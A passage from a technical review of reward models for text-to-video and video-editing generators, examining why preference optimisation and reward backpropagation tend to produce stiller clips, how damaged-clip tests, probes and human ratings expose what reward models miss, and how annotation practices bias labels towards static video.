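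Su and colleagues give three reasons why latent rewards are so easy to exploit. The latent is continuous, so tiny changes to it can move the score. The reward model scores the generator's output directly, with no decoder in between. The path from the score back to the generator's weights is also short, and in their design it runs through network layers that the generator and the reward model share. Training can therefore raise the score by changing the features the score depends on, as well as by changing the video. All three reasons are plausible, but the experiments don't separate their effects. If they matter as much as Su and colleagues suggest, a reward model that scores finished frames should fail more slowly.

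### An image reward on random frames

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a more controlled comparison in *Reward-Forcing*. (Despite the title, this work is separate from that of Lu and colleagues.) They converted Wan2.1 into an autoregressive generator, which produces a video in sequence, a few frames at a time. They trained it on about 1,400 denoising trajectories from the original model, after which its videos had coherent motion but little texture. They then used reward backpropagation with ImageReward, a reward model for still images, to improve the texture.

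The main version applies ImageReward only to the last frame of each clip. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to randomly chosen frames, the motion score fell by more than 10 points. They attribute the drop to ImageReward having no information about how one frame relates to the next. That must be part of the explanation, but ImageReward also lacks this information in the last-frame version, which kept its motion.

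The results probably differ because a reward that can fall on any frame pushes every frame towards the still images that score highest for the prompt, so the frames grow alike, whereas a reward on the last frame constrains only how the clip ends. This is an inference from the design, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it. They also give no table for the random-frame run, so it is unclear how much the result would vary between runs.

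In Zhang and colleagues' evaluation, dynamic degree was 81.94 with the last-frame reward, compared with 72.22 for Self Forcing. A reward with no information about motion therefore doesn't necessarily reduce it. They attribute the result partly to the initial training on trajectories, which taught the generator to produce motion before any reward was used.

The stage of denoising that a reward affects may matter too. In *EasyTune*, Tan, Weng and colleagues (2026) study generators of human motion, which output sequences of body movements instead of video frames. They show that a reward's gradient shrinks at each step as it passes back through the whole denoising chain, so it has almost no effect on the earliest steps. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that a video's motion takes shape early in denoising and its texture late. If both findings carry over, a reward applied to finished video should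 change texture more than motion, while a latent reward that scores half-denoised clips can affect motion more directly. This would help explain the severity of Su and colleagues' result, but none of these papers tested it.

*EasyTune* also improved its generator with an incomplete reward. Tan and colleagues adapted a model built to match text with movements, so their reward measures how well a movement fits its description and includes physical realism only as far as the matching model reflects it. The trained generator still scored 72% better than the earlier generator MLD on FID, a standard measure of how statistically close generated movements are to real ones. However, FID compares whole collections of movements, so a modest amount of sliding feet or floating bodies might not affect it much.

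### PickScore and VideoAlign over a longer run

*Diffusion-DRF* tracks the effects of training well past the point where a developer would normally stop. It compares several rewards on the same 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1 generator and the same prompts. Two of them, PickScore and VideoAlign, are trained reward models. PickScore was trained on people's choices between still images. VideoAlign, these papers' name for Liu and colleagues' VideoReward, gives separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt.

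The curves show the overall score on VBench-2.0, a later benchmark that averages scores for creativity, common sense, controllability, human fidelity and physics. With PickScore, the score fell early and ended far below its value before training. With VideoAlign, it rose at first, then gradually declined. The score was 52.99 before training, 53.55 at VideoAlign's best checkpoint (step 500) and 49.62 at PickScore's best checkpoint.

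The detailed scores don't support reading these curves as evidence of motion loss. On VBench-2.0's separate measure of motion rationality, PickScore's best checkpoint scored 36.78, against 37.36 before training. Most of the damage was to creativity, which fell from 53.79 to 35.97. That fall alone is larger than PickScore's overall loss, because some other scores rose. The benchmark's measure of diversity fell by about half, from 58.6 to 29.5. Training on PickScore had made the clips more alike and often gave them a style that the prompt hadn't requested.

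VideoAlign's later decline is harder to attribute to a missing quality, since one of its three scores measures motion. *Diffusion-DRF* suggests that turning a general vision-language model into a narrow reward model weakens its understanding of video. But one of the paper's own results counts against this as a full explanation, because an unmodified vision-language model, asked only whether the video matched the prompt, produced the same rise and decline.

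The best results came from using an unmodified model as the judge and having it answer many questions per prompt about fit to the prompt, visual quality and physical plausibility. Training on this reward reached a score of 55.38 at step 1,500, but it too collapsed after about 3,000 steps. Removing groups of questions is a fairly direct test of incompleteness because the judge, the generator and the prompts stay the same. Training on any one group alone left the generator with a lower overall score than it had before training. Training only on the physics questions raised the physics score from 48.40 to 56.28 but lowered the creativity score to 37.04. Training only on the questions about fit to the prompt lowered the score for human fidelity, which covers the appearance of people, from 80.65 to 74.88.

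These single-group runs lost 0.5 to 1.2 points in overall score. Three repeats of the full method had a standard deviation of 0.26, and the trained reward models had only one run each. The large drops in creativity are therefore more convincing than the small differences in overall score.

### A reward for motion itself

Lu and colleagues instead rewarded motion. They began with a loss of motion that a reward model had not caused. To get a fast autoregressive student that imitates a slow teacher generator, they used distribution matching distillation, a standard method. The student generates a clip, and the method compares the direction in which the teacher would adjust it with the direction given by a second network fitted to the student's own outputs. The difference between the two directions is the training signal.

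In effect, this minimises a KL divergence averaged over the student's clips. A clean but nearly static clip is quite probable under the teacher, so it receives little correction, and a clip with a lot of motion that the student never produces doesn't enter the average. Lu and colleagues found that students trained this way became more static as training went on, and Zhang and colleagues noticed the same tendency in their own work. Motion loss during fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the reward is faulty.

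As a remedy, they multiplied each clip's training signal by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is VideoAlign's motion-quality score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the weighting. They chose $\beta = 1/2$, so a clip that scores one point higher counts 7.4 times as much. The reward model only supplies this weight and no gradient passes through it, so training cannot search directly for the pixel changes that would raise the score.

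On five-second clips, dynamic degree was 68.05, against 66.38 for Self Forcing. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because the gap amounts to 6 clips out of 360 if VBench's 72 motion prompts were each run with the paper's five seeds. Zhang and colleagues' figure for Self Forcing is 72.22, which is 5.84 points above Lu and colleagues' figure, while the two generators differ by only 1.67. Still, the result shows that training with this reward need not reduce motion on short clips.

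The gap was much larger on one-minute videos, where dynamic degree was 66.95 for the new method and 54.94 for Self Forcing. Twenty people rated 20 sets of long videos from 1 to 4, and gave the new method 3.72 for the richness and naturalness of its motion, against 1.75 for Self Forcing. But the new method also adds a running summary of earlier frames, which stops the generator from copying its first frame. In runs without the reward weighting, removing that summary cut dynamic degree from 43.75 to 35.15, so the gain over Self Forcing can't be credited to the reward alone.

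The next table isolates the effect of the weighting. All rows include the running summary and differ only in whether the reward is used and how strongly. The second column gives the weight of a clip relative to one that scores one point lower.

| Setting | Weight per extra point | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Background consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward weighting | 1 | 43.75 | 71.42 | 95.85 |
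| $\beta = 1$ | 2.7 | 54.68 | 71.73 | 95.14 |
| $\beta = 2/3$ | 4.5 | 60.93 | 70.61 | 95.02 |
| $\beta = 1/2$ (chosen) | 7.4 | 64.06 | 70.57 | 95.07 |
| $\beta = 1/3$ | 20 | 58.59 | 69.29 | 94.94 |
| $\beta = 1/5$ | 148 | 94.53 | 68.26 | 92.40 |

Adding the weighting at its chosen strength raised dynamic degree by 20 points. At the strongest setting, almost every clip contained motion, but imaging quality and background consistency were at their lowest. Training on a reward for motion damaged the qualities that the reward leaves out, a trade-off in the opposite direction from the one in Su and colleagues' run.

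Several explanations could account for motion surviving here and not in Su and colleagues' run, and Lu and colleagues' experiments bear on some of them more than others:

- **Weaker optimisation.** They tested the strength of the weighting. Motion was above the unweighted level at every setting and highest at the strongest, so gentle optimisation is not what preserved it. They did not test a much longer run. Training lasted 600 steps, with the generator updated at only every fifth step. They also did not compare weighting with backpropagation for the same reward, so their claim that avoiding reward gradients makes training more stable remains a conjecture.
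- **Closeness to a teacher.** The run without reward weighting had the same teacher and the same matching loss, and its dynamic degree was only 43.75. Imitating a teacher was therefore not enough. Whether it helps in combination with the reward is unknown, because no run removed or replaced the teacher. Zhang and colleagues did try teachers of 1.3 and 14 billion parameters alongside their image reward and saw no substantial difference, but they report this for general performance and not for motion in particular.
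- **Different data.** This is untested. Lu and colleagues' student learns from its own clips, while Su and colleagues' anchor uses real ones. The data can't explain the 20-point gain within Lu and colleagues' experiment, where they stayed the same, but they could contribute to the difference between the two papers.

The remaining explanation, also the simplest, is that motion survived because the reward measured it. The comparison with and without weighting supports this, but it doesn't show whether the effect came from what the reward measured or from weighting itself. Assigning the same weights by VideoAlign's visual-quality score would separate the two. If motion then fell below 43.75, the effect would depend on what the reward measured. If motion rose anyway, weighting itself would explain part of the effect.

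## Tests that reveal what a reward model misses

Motion may have survived in Lu and colleagues' run because the reward measured it, but this explanation assumes that VideoAlign's motion-quality score responds to motion. A developer can check such an assumption before training by removing some of the motion from a clip and scoring it again. Human comparisons and trial training runs cost more, but developers can learn things from them that scoring alone can't show.

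### Damaging clips on purpose

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, ran this test on edited videos. An editing model receives a video and an instruction, such as to change someone's clothes, and should leave everything else unchanged, including how the person walks. From each edit they built a "motion ladder" of four clips of equal length, made up of the original edit and three versions that repeat frames. If the original edit has frames 1 to 8, the hold-2 version shows frames 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7. The hold-4 version shows 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, and the frozen version repeats frame 1 throughout.

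They scored the ladders of 120 edits from VE-Bench, a human-rated collection made with eight editing models, and counted how often a damaged version scored highest. They tested two learned video reward models, VideoScore and VideoReward, and a composite that adds up scores for instruction-following, preservation of the source video and temporal consistency. The first two rows of the table are simple measures of temporal consistency, warping error and DINO similarity. Warping error shifts each frame along the estimated motion and measures how much the result differs from the next frame. DINO similarity compares the image features of neighbouring frames.

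| Score (mean over edits) | Original | Hold-2 | Hold-4 | Frozen | Damaged version scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warping error (lower is better) | 33.20 | 23.39 | 16.08 | 0.03 | 100% |
| DINO similarity | 0.869 | 0.919 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Composite | – | – | – | – | 97% |
| VideoScore | 3.378 | 3.357 | 3.357 | 3.392 | 80% |
| VideoReward, overall | −1.54 | −1.38 | −1.43 | −1.51 | 76% |
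| VideoReward, motion quality | −0.65 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.13 | 98% |
| VideoReward, text alignment | −0.17 | −0.49 | −0.51 | −0.76 | 22% |

Three of the four candidates are damaged, so a random ordering would put a damaged one first 75% of the time. With 120 edits, 80% and 76% are both within sampling error of 75%. The overall VideoScore and VideoReward scores are therefore close to chance, whereas the composite and the motion-quality score consistently rise as motion is lost.

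VideoReward's overall score barely separates the original from the frozen clip, partly because two of its component scores move in opposite directions. Motion quality is 0.52 higher for the frozen clip and text alignment is 0.59 lower, so a test of the overall score alone would largely miss both changes. Pairwise comparisons also show a preference that isn't visible in the table, with the overall score ranking the original above the hold-2 version in only 35% of cases.

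The composite's problem lies mainly in its temporal-consistency term. Without that term, a damaged version came first in 62% of cases instead of 97%. Even mild damage raises the score because repeating frames lowers the average warping error, although it makes the movement jerky. In a hold-2 clip, half of the neighbouring pairs are identical and have no error. The other pairs are two frames apart, and the averages imply that their error is about 1.4 times the original, less than the doubling that would keep the average unchanged.

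A walking person travels as far in a hold-2 clip as in the original, so a reward model that fails on the clip is failing to detect stutter, not a loss of overall movement. Li, Gao and colleagues also tested other kinds of damage, including a five-times slow-motion version that blends neighbouring frames. A reward model can pass one of these tests and fail another. VideoReward's motion-quality score ranked the original above the slow-motion version in only 11% of cases, but above a version with several short freezes in 69%. VideoScore did better on slow motion (74%) but was at chance on short freezes (48%).

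The motion-quality result casts some doubt on the explanation of Lu and colleagues' run, which used the same score to raise dynamic degree by 20 points. Both findings can be true, because the ladder compares versions of a single clip, while their method compares different clips from the generator. Across the unmodified VE-Bench edits, the score did correlate with the amount of motion (+0.15). But that correlation is weak and, with 120 clips, could be chance, so it is less certain that their reward worked by measuring motion.

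The same weakness appears in robotics. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) describes tests on videos of robots performing tasks expertly, which were damaged in four ways: drifting backwards, looping a segment, shuffling chunks and duplicating frames. The reward from VIPER, an earlier method, fell when chunks were out of order but rose when frames repeated. VIPER scores a video by how well a model predicts it, and repeated frames are easy to predict, which probably explains the rise.

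A general vision-language model did somewhat better than the trained rewards. Li, Gao and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to rate another set of edits, made with the editing model UniVideo, from 1 to 7. Every frozen clip received the lowest score on its ladder, and the frozen clips averaged 3.71. The originals and hold-4 clips both averaged 5.29, and the hold-2 clips averaged 5.38. A developer who tested this judge only on frozen clips would wrongly conclude that it detects damaged motion in general.

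### Checking the damage with human viewers

The reward model's low score for the original would not be a fault if people couldn't see the difference either. Li, Gao and colleagues therefore showed 25 raters 100 pairs of clips and collected 500 votes. The raters preferred the original to the hold-2 version in 96% of votes and to the hold-4 version in 98%. When both clips were genuine edits, the 50 votes split 62% to 38%, which is consistent with chance. The analysis leaves out answers of "about the same", but the published confidence intervals imply that few raters chose that option.

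Another 30 pairs tested made-up motion, with the first frame of an edit animated using the movement from an unrelated video. Every vote favoured the original. VideoReward's motion-quality score matched the human majority on only 30% of these pairs and 20% of the hold-2 pairs, while the composite matched it on 60% and 23%. The motion-quality score therefore misjudges clips with the wrong motion as well as clips with too little.

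The study shows that people notice held frames and dislike them. The human study did not include the slow-motion version, so it is weaker evidence about smooth clips with less movement, which preference optimisation is more likely to produce. People also don't simply want more motion. Across the unmodified VE-Bench edits, the correlation between human ratings and the amount of motion was −0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero.

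### Finding out whether the network registers motion

A reward model can fail on damaged clips because the network never extracted the relevant information, or because it did but the final score doesn't use it. A linear probe helps to tell these cases apart. The researcher takes the network's internal features for two groups of clips and trains a classifier to separate the groups using only a weighted sum of those features. If the classifier works on clips it hasn't seen, the information is present in a form that the scoring layer could easily use.

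Li, Gao and colleagues probed the reward model they had started from, a vision-language model trained on human ratings of edits. They tested the probe on each source video after training it on all the others. It separated originals from frozen clips with 96.2% accuracy. For hold-2 and hold-4 clips, its accuracy was 52.9% (confidence interval 46.6% to 59.1%), which is no better than chance.

From these numbers, the reward model appears to have two different faults. It scored the original above the frozen clip in only 57% of cases, although its features almost always distinguished the two, so its scoring layer was not making full use of the features. Further training on ladder pairs raised the figure to 73%. The figure for hold-2 clips stayed at 47% after the same training, as one would expect if the features don't register mild damage. Li, Gao and colleagues therefore built a reward model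 that also takes the differences between frames as input.

A probe can fail even when the information is present. A more complex classifier or more extensive retraining of the network might find it. Developers should also check how many frames the model receives. If it samples only a few per second, it can receive nearly identical frames from a hold-2 clip and its original, and denser sampling might be enough to fix the problem.

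### Running the optimiser

These tests don't show how a generator will behave once it is trained on the reward. Li, Gao and colleagues tried three ways of optimising edits, and the amount of motion lost depended heavily on the method.

Best-of-N selection caused no comparable loss. The candidates from UniVideo didn't resemble the damaged clips on the ladder, though a larger or more varied pool might contain nearly static edits.

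They then optimised a single clip by adjusting the noise from which generation starts. The first 40 steps matched the clip's appearance to a reference edit, and the next 80 raised only the temporal part of the composite. Motion fell by 55%, while a measure of how well the clip matched its prompt rose from 0.61 to 0.72. The vision-language judge did not detect the loss of motion.

Finally, they trained the editing model itself by backpropagating the reward through the last denoising step. The table shows the average change in motion for three rewards on UniVideo and on a second pipeline built on CogVideoX-2b.

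| Reward | UniVideo, clips with real motion at the start | CogVideoX-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | −61% | +19% |
| VideoScore | −21% | −42% |
| Optical flow | −35% | −88% |

The samples are tiny. CogVideoX-2b had eight source videos, and the p-value of a sign test on the UniVideo clips implies that there were only six. Over all the UniVideo clips, including those that hardly moved to begin with, the composite reduced motion by 28%. Still, the optical-flow reward reduced motion in all eight CogVideoX-2b sources, and VideoScore reduced it in seven.

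Under the composite reward, a damaged version scored highest on every ladder built from UniVideo edits, and training UniVideo with that reward removed motion, as expected. Surprisingly, the same reward increased motion on CogVideoX-2b. Li, Gao and colleagues conclude that the drift depends on the combination of reward and pipeline. That fits the two-quality Gaussian example, where the effect on an unscored quality depends on how the generator's outputs vary. A bad ladder result is therefore a reason to run a short training test on the generator in question, but it is not enough to predict the test's outcome.

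### Benchmark accuracy and results after training

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of labelled comparisons. For language models, there is now fairly direct evidence on how well this works. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four.

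One study used 113 reward models for best-of-N selection, each choosing among the same 16 answers to every prompt. The models' benchmark scores predicted the quality of the chosen answers with a correlation of 0.87. The study also used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm from which GRPO derives. In this training, benchmark scores helped only to identify the poor reward models. Reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results. Some of the top scorers barely improved the language model, mainly those built on a different base model from the one being trained.

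Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found an even weaker relation. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and used a separate reward model as the measure of true quality. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement after training stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

They explain this with a simplified model of reinforcement learning, in which the push on an output's probability is its current probability multiplied by its advantage, here its reward minus the average. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the first two outputs have advantages of 1.44 and 1.24. Multiplying these by their probabilities gives pushes of 0.014 and 0.37. The mediocre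 output gets about 26 times the push of the best one, so training can get stuck on it for a long time even though the reward model ranked every output correctly.

For video, the mediocre output could easily be a clean but nearly static clip, since pretrained generators produce many of them. Training could stay stuck on these clips even if the reward model always scored a clip with rich, natural movement higher. Shang and colleagues prove their result for a single prompt and exact gradients, so it is an open question whether this happens in a real video run.

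Some ranking errors, on the other hand, are harmless. If an output scores below the generator's average, training generally moves away from it, and it makes little difference whether the reward model placed it slightly too high. Shang and colleagues therefore propose a corrected accuracy that counts a comparison as passed when

$$\max_k r(y_k^-) < \max\{\,r(y^+),\ \bar V\,\}$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred output, the $y_k^-$ are the rejected ones and $\bar V$ is the average reward of the generator's own outputs. Suppose that average is 3 and the reward model scores a preferred clip 1 and a rejected clip 2. Ordinary accuracy counts an error, but the corrected version does not. If the rejected clip had scored 4, both would count it. The corrected accuracy usually predicted training results better, though its correlation also stayed below 0.4.

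Errors about very improbable outputs also do little harm in their analysis, because such outputs hardly ever come up in training. A generator almost never shows every second frame twice, as the motion ladder's hold-2 clips do, so mistakes on those clips should be fairly harmless for methods that learn from sampled outputs. This is consistent with the best-of-N result. Reward backpropagation doesn't have this protection, because the gradient can lead towards clips that the generator has never produced. Generators often produce nearly static clips, so mistakes about them can do harm under either kind of method.

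Reward model accuracy predicts training results in some settings. *RoboReward* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy on held-out robot episodes and the success of reinforcement learning with it. The labels came from a simulator with access to the true reward, so the reward model could not learn to overlook things its labels had missed. *Reward Auditor* (2025) measured how unreliable reward models become when their inputs are altered, and found a rank correlation of −0.881 between this unreliability and the performance of the trained language models under similar alterations. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which covers preferences that differ between users, claims that its scores are more closely linked to results after both best-of-N selection and PPO than those of other benchmarks.

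In the successful cases, the test seems to have resembled the eventual use. Razin, Wang and colleagues point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that during training a reward model scores only the current generator's outputs on the training prompts, so accuracy on a benchmark made from other models' outputs can mislead. For a video reward model, this is a reason to have people compare a few hundred clips from the generator being trained, and to repeat the comparison partway through training. Even then, a single accuracy figure averages over easy and hard cases, so it may hide a weakness on long outputs.

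### Monitoring a training run

People can look at only a few samples during training, so developers rely on automatic measures, but averages of these measures can hide large changes. In *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 with DanceGRPO on VideoAlign's scores. The VBench total fell only from 79.58 to 79.46, while the score for spatial relationships fell from 68.08 to 62.89 and the score for scenes rose from 22.38 to 25.79. Their results table omits dynamic degree, so it doesn't show whether the clips became stiller.

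The spread of rewards within each group is also worth checking. Li, Liang and colleagues found that the scores bunch together as training goes on. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies whatever differences remain. Four clips scoring 3.00, 3.00, 3.00 and 3.01 get advantages of about −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and 1.7. The last clip therefore receives a stronger push than a clip that scored a full point above the average in the earlier example, even if the 0.01 difference is noise.

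The VBench total is a particularly poor guide to stillness. In Lu and colleagues' comparison of generators on five-second clips, LongLive has a total of 83.22 but a dynamic degree of only 40.83, while CausVid has a lower total, 82.88, and a dynamic degree of 61.11. VBench gives dynamic degree so little weight that LongLive's 20-point deficit lowers its total by only about 1.2 points, which it makes up with higher scores on other measures. On one-minute videos, LongLive has a slightly higher total than Self Forcing (79.53 against 79.34) despite a much lower dynamic degree (35.54 against 54.94).

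Dynamic degree would be a bad replacement, however. Viewers in the same study rated LongLive's motion on long videos at 2.38 out of 4, compared with 1.75 for Self Forcing. Self Forcing's videos deteriorate noticeably over a minute, and dynamic degree doesn't penalise this.

To measure deterioration, Lu and colleagues divide each one-minute video into thirty clips of two seconds and compute VBench's imaging quality for each. The drift is the standard deviation of these thirty scores:

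$$\text{drift} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{29}\sum_{j=1}^{30}(s_j-\bar s)^2}$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of clip $j$ and $\bar s$ is the average over the video. The result is averaged over all videos. Self Forcing has a drift of 5.08, CausVid 2.91, LongLive 2.53 and Lu and colleagues' own method 2.51. Viewers' ratings of long-range consistency put the four generators in the same order. This is encouraging, but four generators are few, and the ratings separate LongLive (2.79) from Lu and colleagues' method (3.60) far more clearly than drift does.

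Drift is a standard deviation, so it doesn't show whether quality is rising or falling. A video whose imaging quality sinks steadily from 70 to 60 has a drift of about 3.0, and so does one that alternates between 62 and 68. A video that is equally blurred throughout has a drift of zero, as does a frozen one. Low drift can therefore mean lost motion. When Lu and colleagues removed the reward weighting from their method, drift improved from 2.51 to 1.77 even though dynamic degree fell by 20 points. Selecting on drift alone would have favoured the version with less motion.

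Neither drift nor dynamic degree detects a change of identity. If a man's face slowly turns into someone else's while every frame stays sharp, imaging quality remains constant and the clip still counts as moving. VBench's subject consistency should fall, but in this comparison it barely distinguished the generators. CausVid scored 97.92 and LongLive 97.96, although viewers rated their long-range consistency at 1.81 and 2.79. Viewers rated Lu and colleagues' method highest, yet its subject consistency was lower than both, at 97.26.

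All three measures can miss repetition. A one-minute video that loops the same two seconds of a man waving has no drift, counts as moving and keeps its subject consistent. Comparing the first and last few seconds side by side would reveal a changed face, but someone has to watch more of the video to notice the loop.

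## How preference labels come to favour slow, clean video

A reward model can miss motion because the labels it was trained on already favour clips with little of it. Even if it reproduces those labels perfectly, it may push a generator towards stillness. DPO has the same problem because it trains on the labels directly. The bias in the labels depends largely on which clips annotators compare and what they are told to look for.

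### From clips to labels

The VideoReward dataset is a good example of careful labelling. Liu and colleagues ran 16,000 prompts through their twelve generators to get 108,000 short clips. They arranged these into 182,000 triplets, each containing a prompt and two clips from different generators. Three annotators judged each triplet, and a reviewer settled disagreements. The annotators recorded a winner or a tie separately for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment, and rated each clip from 1 to 5.

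One of the six points in the guidelines for motion quality is that movement should be clear and scenes should not be still. The other five cover stability between frames, physical plausibility, harmonious movement, clean edges and clarity. A clip that hardly moves can do well on most of these five, which may help explain why VideoReward's motion-quality score rose when Li, Gao and colleagues froze their clips.

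Training on comparisons instead of ratings improved accuracy most for motion. On a separate benchmark of 26,500 labelled pairs, the gain was 7.9 points for motion quality, 3.5 for visual quality and 0.7 for text alignment.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model has no place for ties. Liu and colleagues used an extended version with a constant $\theta > 1$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(A \succ B) - P(B \succ A)$$

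With $\theta$ set to 5, the model gives two clips with equal scores a 67% chance of a tie. If A scores one point higher, the chances are 35% for a win by A, 58% for a tie and 7% for a win by B. If A scores three points higher, its chance of winning is 80%. Training on ties pulls the two clips' scores together, whereas the ordinary model often gave tied clips clearly different scores.

Ties were especially common for motion. Random scores reached 59% accuracy on motion when ties counted, because a scorer with no information does best by calling every pair a tie. This implies that annotators saw no winner on motion in about 59% of the benchmark pairs, compared with 47% for visual quality and 37% for text alignment. VideoReward reached 66.03% on motion with ties included, only seven points above the random baseline. On pairs with a winner, it was 74.70% accurate, well ahead of the other reward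 models tested but still wrong on about one pair in four.

VideoReward is built on a vision-language model in which each position can draw only on what came before it. Liu and colleagues placed the tokens for the visual and motion scores after the video but before the prompt, and the token for the text-alignment score after the prompt. Otherwise, the same video could get different visual-quality scores when paired with different prompts. Using separate tokens raised motion accuracy from 72.40% to 74.70%.

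The drawback is that the motion score can't depend on the prompt, so only the text-alignment score can penalise a horse that stands still when it should gallop. Liu and colleagues used reward gradients to steer a generator as it produced each clip. When the reward counted only visual and motion quality, the steered clips beat the unsteered ones on motion quality 93% of the time, but on text alignment only 27%. VideoReward also receives just two frames per second, too few to show brief stutters reliably.

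### Why the stiller clip wins

*DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference labels for video systematically favour clips with little motion. Often one clip in a pair is nearly static but clean, while the other has the requested movement but also distorted limbs or flicker. Annotators tend to choose the clean one.

Annotators can end up favouring still clips even if they judge only by visible artefacts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of moving clips have artefacts but only 20% of still clips do. Annotators choose whichever clip has no artefacts, and call a tie if both or neither have them. Out of 100 pairs of one still and one moving clip, the still clip wins 48, the moving clip wins 8, and 44 are ties. If the developer discards the ties, as is usual for DPO, the still clip wins 86% of the remaining comparisons. A generator trained on these labels could learn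 to produce cleaner motion, but producing less motion is probably easier to learn.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect on their text-to-video generator. They produced two five-second clips for each of 30,000 prompts, starting from independent noise, and collected human labels. About 10,000 pairs had a winner. They then trained the generator with the Flow-DPO loss and tested it on MotionBench, which has 419 prompts that describe action. Dynamic degree, the percentage of clips classed as moving, fell from 83.69 to 72.55, while imaging quality rose from 56.26 to 61.20. At five clips per prompt, that is about 230 fewer moving clips out of 2,095, too large a drop to be chance. On VideoJAM-bench, which has 128 prompts with difficult motion, dynamic degree fell less, from 84.16 to 80.25.

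Annotators' instructions may explain part of this bias. Wu and colleagues asked annotators to consider text alignment, visual quality and temporal consistency, but not the amount of motion. Similarly, annotators for *Diffusion-APO* (2026) had to focus strictly on geometric distortion and visual realism, though this included whether motion looked natural. Li, Gao and colleagues' raters rejected stuttering copies when both clips were otherwise equally clean, which shows that people do care about motion, but the bias appears when annotators have to weigh motion against artefacts.

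Separate labels for each quality help only if developers combine them sensibly. *Reward Lightning* (2026) used five annotators, who rated clips from 1 to 3, and gave motion and text alignment twice the weight of visual quality. Suppose a still clip gets 3 for visual quality, 2 for motion and 2 for text alignment, while a moving clip gets 2, 3 and 2. The clips tie at 7 points with equal weights, but the moving clip wins by 12 to 11 with the paper's weights.

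*Through the PRISM* (2026) is more cautious and keeps a pair only if the overall winner does not lose on any individual quality. It would drop a pair that sets a clean, still clip against a flawed, moving one if annotators preferred the moving clip on motion. This removes a potentially biased label, but also leaves the training data with no examples of how people weigh motion against visual flaws. If annotators instead take "motion quality" to mean an absence of glitches, the still clip wins on motion too and the pair stays in.

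Bias can also enter when developers use overall preferences to set how much each feature of a video counts towards the reward. In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a vision-language model to answer 64 yes/no questions about a video. The reward is a weighted sum of the answers, with weights fitted by logistic regression to overall human preferences on 1,795 pairs of videos. If people chose the stiller clips in those pairs, the regression can give movement a negative weight, even if the individual answers are accurate.

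Wu and colleagues point out that human preference in Xu and colleagues' data correlates negatively with object motion. They took 10,000 generated clips and made a frozen copy of each by repeating a single frame. VisionReward preferred the frozen copy 68% to 71% of the time, depending on which frame they repeated. VideoReward preferred it only 18% to 20% of the time, a much better result than on Li, Gao and colleagues' edited videos.

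### Comparing clips that move alike

Wu and colleagues' remedy begins with the pairs. If both clips contain the same motion, a label can't favour the one that moves less. To produce such a pair, they take a real video $x$ and mix it with two different samples of noise:

$$x^{(1)} = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon^{(1)}, \qquad x^{(2)} = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon^{(2)}$$

The generator then denoises both mixtures. Wu and colleagues draw $\eta$ between 0.65 and 0.8 for each pair. At $\eta = 0.75$, each mixture is one quarter video and three quarters noise, and a generator that normally takes 40 denoising steps would run only the last 30. The skipped steps normally determine the overall motion, so both results keep the movement of the real video but differ in details such as hands and faces.

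In the invented example, if both clips in a pair moved, each would have a 60% chance of artefacts. Each would be the only clean clip in 24 of 100 such pairs, so stillness would no longer affect which clip wins.

Both copies need the same amount of noise. When Wu and colleagues used different amounts, the copy with less noise usually won. The DPO loss fell quickly, but the generator's videos didn't improve. Wu and colleagues suspect that the generator had learned to recognise statistical traces of the noise level instead of what people preferred.

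*Reg-DPO* (2025) avoids annotators by treating a real video as the winner and a generated one as the loser. This saves time, since the team's annotators had needed about ten days to label 9,788 pairs. The method first filters out static scenes, so the winners should contain motion. But real and generated videos differ in many ways unrelated to quality, and a generator might take a similar shortcut by learning those differences too.

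StructuralDPO, Wu and colleagues' version with one label per matched pair, had a dynamic degree of 79.95 on MotionBench. It recovered about two-thirds of the motion that ordinary DPO had lost. The remaining loss suggests that the matching was imperfect or that the labels were not the only cause. Visual quality and text alignment were slightly worse than with ordinary DPO.

This is partly because matched pairs are less varied, but Wu and colleagues also identify a problem with the DPO loss. In a matched pair, most of the picture is nearly identical and looks fine in both clips, so the pull towards the preferred clip and the push away from the rejected one should almost cancel there. However, an artefact in one part of a clip also makes the generator's predictions less accurate in the rest of it. The rejected clip therefore has a larger prediction error and a larger gradient in the shared areas,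 so training makes the generator slightly worse at areas that had nothing wrong with them.

They checked the premise on Flux, an open image generator, by blurring a central patch covering 6.25% of each of 5,195 images. Stronger blur produced a larger extra error in the untouched area. This supports the explanation, though they did not train Flux on the pairs.

### Labelling each second

DenseDPO, the full method, adds a label for each second of video, with annotators picking a winner or a tie. This is practical because the clips are matched, so the third second of each shows the same part of the action. In more than 60% of pairs, each clip won at least one segment. Training on a single label for the whole clip would have rewarded the winner's bad seconds along with its good ones.

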